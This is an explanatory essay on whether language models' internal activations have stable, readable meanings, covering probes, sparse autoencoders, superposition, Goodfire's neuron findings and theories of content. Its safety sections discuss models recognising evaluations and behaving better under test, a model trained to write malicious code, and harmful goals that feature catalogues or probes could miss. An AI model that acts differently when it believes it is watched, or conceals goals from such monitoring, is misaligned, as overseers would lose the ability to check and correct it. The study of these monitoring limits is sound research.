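# Do the Internal Representations of Language Models Have Fixed Meanings That Safety Researchers Can Read?

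## What would it mean to read a model's internal states?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well, and nobody designs the resulting procedure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Much of this research examines the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer, and tries to say in ordinary language what they represent. If this works, a developer could check how a model represents its situation without relying on what it writes.

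Researchers who read a model's internal states assume that the states have content, that the content is stable enough to recognise in a new situation, and that their tool reports it correctly. Each assumption can fail while the others hold, and an experiment often gives evidence about only one of them.

### From text to activations

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a long series of layers. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next. For the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and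 runs the model again.

Each layer has two steps. The attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "Orleans" can take in the fact that "New" came before it. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector; each adds its output to what is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

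*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The paper describes it as a communication channel because the layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one position in the text.

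Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual entries of the residual stream therefore have no special status, so researchers often look for meaning in directions, which combine many entries.

Suppose a researcher feeds a model two true statements and records the activations (2, 3) and (4, 5), then feeds it two false ones and records (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The averages are (3, 4) for the true statements and (0, 0) for the false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The researcher scores a new activation by taking its dot product with this direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The activation (5, 1) scores 0.6 × 5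 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8, and the activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The two averages score 5 and 0, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 2.5. With that cut-off, the first new statement is classified as true and the second as false.

The activation (6, −2) also scores 2.0, although it is far from (2, 1), because the score measures only how far an activation extends along the direction. The arithmetic also doesn't establish that the direction has anything to do with truth. If the true statements in the sample were also shorter or more familiar than the false ones, the subtraction would have produced the same direction, and "length" or "familiarity" would fit it equally well. Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, find their direction by optimization instead of subtraction, but they score new activations in the same way and have the same problem.

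### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

Philosophers call the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. In the example, the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the content, if the researcher is right, is that a statement is true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction to interpretability researchers because the field's favourite word, "feature", blurs it. Researchers use the word sometimes for a vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a content, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

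Researchers use the word "feature" both for content, meaning what is represented, and for vehicles, meaning the structures inside the model that represent it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first uses the word for properties of the input to which neurons respond. It then considers three working definitions without settling on one. A feature could be any function of the input, any property that people can interpret, or any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. All three treat features as content, though the third identifies them by their vehicles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish content from vehicle. For them a feature is a property such as "is written in French", its value is how far a given text has that property, and a feature direction is the vector that carries the value inside the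 model. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which makes it a vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several kinds of vehicle that are called features, including neurons, directions and parts of circuits.

The ambiguity matters when someone reports that a model "has a deception feature". They may mean that researchers measured a direction that separates deceptive texts from honest ones, or that the model represents deception, which requires further argument. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about the word "representation", which many AI researchers apply to any internal pattern of activity. He reserves it for patterns that stand for something. Philosophers have rival theories of what makes a pattern stand for something,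 variously based on causes, use or structure.

### Fixed content and its alternative

With these terms the central claim can take a precise form. Write C(v, c) for the content of vehicle v in context c. The fixed-content claim is that for any two contexts c₁ and c₂ in which v occurs,

C(v, c₁) = C(v, c₂).

In the example, a high score along (0.6, 0.8) would then mean "true" in a chemistry lesson, in a novel and in the hundredth message of an argument. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break activations down into a learned dictionary of directions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that common interpretations of these tools rest on an assumption of this sort.

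The fixed-content claim allows one content to have several vehicles, so it is compatible with Barez and colleagues' point that a direction which steers a model towards refusing requests need not be the only way the model encodes refusal. The claim also does not follow from the stability of concepts. The concept of a financial institution is the same wherever it occurs, but the word "bank" does not always express it, and a direction might resemble the word more than the concept.

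On the alternative view, content depends on the vehicle and the context together, and fixed content is the special case in which the context makes no difference. Words like "I" are familiar examples of context-dependent content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indexicals* sets out the best-known theory of them, by the philosopher David Kaplan. When Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher", they say different things, and one may be right while the other is wrong. Yet "I" follows a single rule, which is that in any context it refers to the speaker. Kaplan calls this rule the word's character and represents it as a function that takes a context and returns a content. A listener who knows the rule and can see who is talking can always recover the content of "I", even though it varies with the speaker.

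The same holds, in principle, for a direction. Suppose that high scores along (0.6, 0.8) go with true statements in ordinary exchanges, and with false ones after a user has asked for the opposite of every answer. A researcher who knows this and can see whether the user has made the request reads a score of 3.8 correctly in both situations, while one who relies on the label "true" misreads every statement in the second. Lampinen and colleagues raise a third possibility about a very similar case, which is that the direction may have represented something else all along, such as which answer is the correct one to give at this point. If so, the content never changed and the researcher's label was wrong from the start.

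To read context-dependent content, a reader needs to know both the context and the function from context to content. The context may be hard to find out. On Kaplan's account, the reference of "tomorrow" depends on the date, which is public, but the reference of "that" depends on the speaker's pointing or intention, which a listener may have to guess. Similarly, if the content of a direction depends on the wording of the prompt, a researcher can look at the prompt. But if it depends on the role the model is currently playing, the researcher must first find out the role, perhaps from other activations whose content may also depend on context. The function may also be hard to learn. A reader can learn the few meanings of "bank", but if a direction's content followed no pattern from one context to the next, researchers could not interpret it in a context that nobody had studied.

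Some methods try to average out the effects of context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces one such method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation at a given layer would shift the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. The averaging separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses that state in a particular prompt. This general disposition is worth measuring, but it is not the same as the state's content on a given occasion, and the two may differ when that content varies a great deal.

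### Four things called context

The word "context" itself covers at least four things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

The surrounding text is the nearest influence on what an activation represents. At the first layer, the vector for "bank" encodes little more than the token itself. Attention then adds information from the context, so by the middle layers the activation for "bank" in a sentence with "river" differs from the one in a sentence with "savings". This is consistent with fixed meanings, because the activation has changed along with the meaning. A counterexample would be the same direction, with the same score, representing different things in the two sentences.

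The whole conversation is a larger unit, which includes the participants' roles and the claims they have left unchallenged, some made many pages earlier. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating factual from non-factual answers at the start of a conversation could later reverse the two for questions about the topic under discussion. Answers to general science questions mostly stayed where they were.

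A researcher may also mean the range of inputs on which a method was built and tested. That range is a fact about the method and may have no bearing on the content of the model's internal states. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for "this is an evaluation" by subtraction, as in the example above, from 36 combinations of wordings: six ways to announce a test, each paired with six ways to suggest ordinary use, around identical task text. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means an identical direction. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four models of one family, changing the wording moved the correlation between model size and score from −0.82 to +0.94. Noël presents this as a finding about the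 measuring instrument and leaves open whether models represent that they are being evaluated. When a direction fails on new inputs, its content may have changed, or its label may have been wrong from the start.

The last part of the context is the world outside the model. Kaplan's contexts include a time, a place and a possible world as well as a speaker. Suppose a model runs on the text "the meeting is today" once on Monday and once on Tuesday, with identical activations. If the state at "today" refers to a day at all, it refers to a different day in each run, and inspecting the activations could not reveal the difference. The same is true of a command that deletes files in a sandbox in one run and on a live server in another, if the input text is the same. Whether a situation really is a test is often a fact of this kind, which the model can judge only from cues in its input.

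### What safety researchers hope to read

The oldest goal of reading a model's internal states is to find beliefs that differ from its statements. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. The written justification might cite experience when the computation relied on race or gender, and reading the model's internal states could reveal the difference. They also see this as a way to detect deception.

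A second hope is to detect harmful intentions, but a list of active concepts is not enough for that. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't show whether the system treats it as a goal, a description of the world or a supposition. Still, single words can be suggestive. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

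Researchers also look for evaluation awareness, which is when a model internally treats its situation as a test, whether or not it says so. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test doesn't show how it would behave otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test and non-test prompts are linearly separable in the residual stream of every model examined, at some layers, and that the models' outputs only partly reflect this distinction. The probe also generalised to benchmarks outside its training data. This is good evidence that the activations carry some relevant signal, but it doesn't establish what the signal is, because new benchmarks tend to resemble old ones and the probe could be detecting that resemblance.

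In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its layout. She trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and ordinary user requests as examples of deployment. She then tested it on prompts whose layout no longer indicated their purpose, including user requests that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She also trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation".

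| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in conversational form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was almost perfect on prompts that resembled its training data, so a developer would have had good reason to trust it. But its label was wrong, because the probe was detecting the layout of a benchmark. In use, it would flag a teacher who pastes in a quiz and miss a test written as a chat. The second error is more dangerous, because the developer would conclude that the model had not detected the test and would accept its good behaviour as genuine.

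The second probe did much better, which suggests that the problem was the training examples and that the activations hold something closer to the purpose of a prompt. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Devbunova studied one fairly small model and used the opening lines of scripted dialogues as a stand-in for conversational tests. The second probe was also scored on prompts from the same sources as its training data, so the probe may have learned to tell those sources apart. Both probes labelled every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use. The scores alone don't show whether the model doesn't treat those prompts as tests or does so in a way that neither probe can detect.

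## Do activations break down into features with fixed meanings?

The case for fixed meanings is that a model may give each concept its own direction in activation space, which researchers could recover. Any activation would then break down into a short list of concepts, and each concept would keep its direction from one text to the next. Much interpretability research from 2022 onwards looked for these directions. It found many useful ones, but attempts to find a single correct list have mostly failed, and since October 2026 some researchers have argued that such a list was never needed.

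### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that how far an activation extends along that direction gives the degree to which the concept applies. One reason to expect this is that a neuron first takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. This sum is a dot product, so the neuron can detect whatever lies along one direction in a single step. Researchers also found evidence for the hypothesis long before today's models, when they showed that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Further evidence came in 2024, when Anthropic strengthened a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

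Such results support a weak version of the hypothesis, that models represent many concepts as directions. No number of successful examples can establish the strong version, that models represent everything this way.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but a language model has to handle far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. Superposition is the idea that the model gets around this limit by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.01 (1/√n), so a score along one includes only a little of the other. But if k other concepts are active at full strength, together they disturb the score by about √(k/n), which is 0.1 for 100 concepts and 1, as large as the signal itself, for 10,000. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active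 at a time.

A plane is large enough for a small example. Take three unit vectors 120 degrees apart and let them stand for three properties of a text:

French: F = (1, 0)
law: L = (−0.5, 0.87)
verse: V = (−0.5, −0.87)

An ordinary French text has the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with the French, legal and verse vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that discards negative scores would keep only French. This lets three concepts fit into two dimensions. A French legal text has the activation F + L = (0.5, 0.87) and scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which gives the right concepts at half strength once the negative score is discarded. A French legal text in verse has the activation F + L + V = (0, 0), the same as a text with none of the three properties.

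Superposition would also explain polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. If a network stores each concept along a direction that involves many neurons, each neuron will help represent many concepts, and its activity will be hard to interpret on its own.

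### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover directions that no single neuron marks. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on a large sample of a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find the kinds of text on which two language models differ, has both steps in their usual form:

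f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and there are usually many more columns than the activation has dimensions. In the classic version, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

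The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for each unit of feature strength, so that training favours dictionaries that describe each activation with few features. Developers usually fix the directions at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A newer variant, TopK, instead keeps only the k strongest features for each activation.

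Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, and training produces features only as numbered directions. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. *NeuronScope* (2026) automates this procedure for neurons. One language-model agent drafts broad explanations from the strongest passages, other agents split the drafts into single ideas and group these into distinct meanings, and a final agent checks the wording against the neuron's measured activations and revises it. A label based only on the strongest passages may not fit the feature's weaker activations.

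Even so, early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed the activations of a one-layer model with 512 neurons into learned features. A rater scored how well they could explain each unit's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, but that researchers had since made very significant progress on it.

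### One activation, two dictionaries

The French legal text shows why good reconstruction does not identify the right dictionary. F, L and V form a single-property dictionary. A pair dictionary could instead have vectors for pairs of properties, with French law at (0.5, 0.87), French verse at (0.5, −0.87) and legal verse at (−1, 0). These are also three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and with suitable strengths either dictionary can reconstruct both activations below exactly.

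| Text | Activation | Single-property dictionary | Pair dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | French | French law + French verse |
| French law | (0.5, 0.87) | French + law | French law |

Describing the legal text takes one feature with the pair dictionary and two with the single-property dictionary. The pair dictionary describes the ordinary French text using its features for French law and French verse, although the text contains neither.

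The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so only the sparsity penalty can make one dictionary score better than the other. Suppose that a share p of all texts has one of the three properties and the rest have two. In units of λ, the average penalty is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p for the single-property dictionary and p × 2 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + p for the pair dictionary. The single-property dictionary has the lower average penalty if p is above one half, and the pair dictionary does if p is below it. Which dictionary scores better therefore depends on how often the properties occur together in the researcher's sample of text, even if the model is the same.

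The model's later layers may use directions from both dictionaries. One neuron might respond to F and promote French words, while another responds to F + L and helps retrieve an article of the French civil code. A researcher could merge the two dictionaries, but then there would be several ways to write the same activation, and nothing about the activation would determine which one is correct.

### The search for a unique dictionary

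Real dictionaries have behaved much like these toy ones. An early sign was feature splitting, in which a larger SAE trained on the same activations often replaces a feature for a broad concept with several features for narrower ones. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled basis for preferring the finer list or the coarser one. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. A large enough SAE could give every activation in its training data its own feature, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them.

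An SAE's features depend on the random seed that sets its weights before training, as well as on the size researchers choose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the model and data the same. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one of the MLPs in Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The pattern held across several layers of three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs with the classic penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of SAE features is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

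Their result has two possible explanations. The model may have a fixed set of features, much larger than 131,000, with each training run finding a different sample of them. Alternatively, many of the features may be products of the training run. Leask and Al Moubayed (2025) report evidence that bears on both explanations in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where "canonical units" means a unique and complete list of atomic features. They first moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's performance, so they carried information it had missed, while others could only replace features it already had. The smaller SAE's list of features was therefore incomplete, which is consistent with the first explanation.

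They then trained another SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the dictionary directions of an existing SAE. Features from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from smaller dictionaries, much as "French law" breaks down into "French" and "law". A larger dictionary thus adds features that a smaller one missed, but also combinations of features that the smaller one already had, so researchers cannot get a complete list simply by enlarging the dictionary.

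Some concepts cannot be represented by a single direction, however large the dictionary. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A position on a circle takes two numbers, because different positions can have the same value along any one axis. Tuesday and Thursday, for example, have the same value along the axis through Wednesday. SAEs represent such shapes poorly. Suppose a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covered the circle with m evenly spaced features, one active at a time. The largest squared error would be sin²(180°/m), or 0.15 with 8 features, 0.04 with 16 and 0.01 with 32. Each larger SAE would reconstruct the circle more accurately but split the features further, even though the model still represented a single quantity.

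The dictionaries also leave out much of the information in a model's activations. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then its leading model. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Confidence in SAEs fell as a result. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey from September 2026, reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text.

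### The strong feature hypothesis

Better SAEs might fix some of these faults, but in 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against a more basic assumption, which he called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that every direction the model uses has one meaning that people can understand on its own. Together, these claims imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. They also suggest a safety strategy of checking that every feature in the catalogue is harmless.

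Smith accepts that many concepts have directions but objects to concluding that all do. One objection is that there is no given list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be a single concept or a family of breeds, and a model that handles three colours and three shapes could have six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. Another is that a computation may need variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and someone who didn't understand the program couldn't interpret the counter by looking at the texts on which it was high.

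Smith also questions the fixed-content claim itself, that a feature has one meaning everywhere. In Pythia, a family of small open models, he examined features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. For many of these features, the texts that produced the strongest activations suggested a narrower role. Smith draws on Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and different circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a task together) may use it differently. The observation is informal and comes from small models, but it exposes a weakness in automatic labelling, which is based on what activates a feature and not on what the feature then does.

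His last argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge or goals without representing them anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because searching many moves ahead gave that move a better expected result. The preference is real and explains how the program plays, but the program may have no internal state that represents the reason for it. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that promote its reproduction without representing reproduction. If a language model pursued a harmful goal without representing it, even a perfect catalogue of the model's features would not include that goal.

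This establishes only a possibility. Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and nobody has shown that a model has a dangerous tacit goal. But the possibility means that the absence of such a goal from the catalogue doesn't show that the model lacks one.

### Goodfire's return to neurons

All of this work assumes that interpretability has to move beyond the single neuron as its unit, a view that *Agentic Large Language Models* still described as the consensus in October 2026. In the same month, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the American interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the view he now rejects.

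This position is mathematically possible because individual MLP neurons, unlike the entries of the residual stream, have a special status: the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that this makes networks more likely to concentrate meaning in single neurons, though it does not eliminate polysemantic ones.

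Cammarata re-examined the most famous polysemantic neuron, which is in the image model InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share. This explanation makes predictions about other images, so it is more than a new label. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

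He also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across a set of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. He finds that no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it learns. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

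Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main meaning and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, but the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 90% and 1.7% figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. In a random sample of 500 of its neurons, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%.

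The number of jobs a pole has depends on how one counts them. Cammarata says that the share changes with how many weak activations one includes and with what one regards as a single thing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Dividing neurons into poles is also a choice. Neurons in recent models multiply two numbers, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) points out that the four possible combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. Two positive numbers and two negative numbers both give a positive product, so one pole can still combine two functions.

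Prediction is a better test than counting, and Goodfire's technical paper of November 2026 relies on it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

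- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Filling in activations that a judge had guessed from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
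- **Writing.** From the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are demanding by the standards of earlier labelling, and the simulation test is especially useful because it measures an effect on the model. But they are weakest at ruling out other causes of a neuron's firing, which is where safety needs them most. Random text is an easy comparison. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, but this does not show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The simulation result concerns strong activations, and a text that excites a neuron shows only that the description covers one cause of its firing.

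Tigges and colleagues allow that a neuron can have more than one meaning. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given text and which later neurons use its output, and then group these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons have one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect, and the rest have a few. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare tornado mode. On this account, researchers may not be able to tell which mode is active from the neuron's activation alone, but they can tell from its connections to the other active neurons. A later neuron could respond only to the tornado mode by combining the Colorado neuron's output with signals about storms.

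On this theory, what the neuron represents depends on the activity of the rest of the network. If the theory is right, researchers can read the neuron only together with its neighbours.

### How far the neuron results extend

Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. On this evidence, a reader could ignore most neurons most of the time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of conventional models,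 so a reader would have more neurons to interpret per token in a larger model. Goodfire's own model needed 12% of its active neurons when the count included a group of always-on neurons that the original test had left alone.

The neuron results also help explain why SAE features vary between training runs. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that approximate what an MLP does to its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features matched single neurons in both direction and activation. The remaining features varied with the random seed, but many of them represented interpretable concepts that no single neuron did, so the neurons don't provide a complete set of concepts either.

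Safety researchers take many of their readings from the residual stream rather than from neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little superposition among the neurons because interference would cause too much noise. She does expect something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If she is right, the directions that probes rely on could overlap even if Goodfire's findings are correct.

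Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Both were responding to the October essay. The November tests partly address Potts's objection but not Hilton's, because describing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain what a model does with millions of them.

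### Can several decompositions be correct?

Williams and colleagues argue that the whole search rests on the mistaken assumption of "One True Decomposition". Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these descriptions is the only correct one. The philosophers recommend explanatory pluralism, in which scientists use several overlapping models for different purposes. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

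Pluralism accounts well for feature splitting. Whether a researcher wants one feature for dogs or forty for breeds depends on the question, and Leask and Al Moubayed suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. Pluralism also allows neurons and SAE features to coexist. It fits the seed results less well. Organs and cells are different levels of one body, and biologists can say how cells make up an organ. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed, however, are at the same level and serve the same purpose, so a difference in purpose cannot explain why most of their features differ. A pluralist can reply that both are correct if each translates into the other, as the two dictionaries of French, law and verse do. Researchers would have to show that this holds for each pair of real dictionaries, including whatever both leave out.

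Having many acceptable dictionaries is a bigger problem for ruling out a harmful feature than for finding one. If any dictionary contains a direction that reliably makes the model deceive people, the danger is real even if other dictionaries don't list it. To certify that a model lacks a harmful feature, someone could check every entry if there were one correct and complete dictionary. But when many dictionaries are acceptable, checking one shows only that the feature is missing from that dictionary, and training another with a different seed might produce it. For example, the single-property dictionary has no entry for French law, although a model that uses it can represent French law perfectly well.

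Accurate labels for individual features can miss what the features do in combination. Nanda's example, in Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Each label would be accurate and harmless. A dictionary of 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs and 375 trillion triples, so nobody could inspect them all. Dictionaries also fail to capture some of what is in the network, and Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's worry that much of the network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If Cammarata's sample is representative, about 92,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons have no single main meaning.

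A certifier could make a claim about every direction without using a dictionary. By training a linear probe on examples of the harmful state and of harmless ones, the certifier would search the whole space, and could find the direction for French law whether or not a dictionary listed it. If no linear probe could separate the examples, that would be evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features. But the certifier must already have examples of the harm, and the result would cover only linear directions and the kinds of input tested.

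Most models would fail such a test anyway, since even a harmless model needs to represent deception to warn a user about a scam. A useful certificate would have to cover how the model uses that representation, and in which situations. Researchers can test this by intervening on the model, but only one situation at a time, which gives much less assurance than the catalogue once seemed to offer.

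## What makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another?

Researchers can learn what a state does by intervening on it, but they still have to work out what it represents. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones might represent truth or only something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely repeated. A theory of content is a general account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. In an example from Williams and colleagues, it would explain why a state represents cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have proposed theories based on the information a state carries, the function it has acquired, how a system uses it, and the best interpretation of the system as a whole. These theories also differ over whether the same state can represent different things in different contexts.

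### Information

Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Informational theories build content out of connections like these. Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known version, set a strict standard. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and the right background conditions. Other theorists accept a state that merely makes p more probable, or measure the connection with Shannon's mutual information:

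I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at the state S, and H(T | S) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing S. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose a researcher gives a model 50 true sentences and 50 false ones, and an internal state is on for 45 of the true sentences and 5 of the false ones. Without looking at the state, the researcher has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a sentence is true. A sentence is true 90% of the time when the state is on and false 90% of the time when the state is off. Looking at the state therefore reduces the uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the state carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about whether a sentence is true.

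Now suppose that people often assert each of the 50 true sentences and rarely assert the 50 false ones. The state is then on for 45 of the 50 often-asserted sentences and 5 of the 50 others, so it also carries 0.53 bits about "often asserted". No further calculation on these 100 sentences can separate the two properties.
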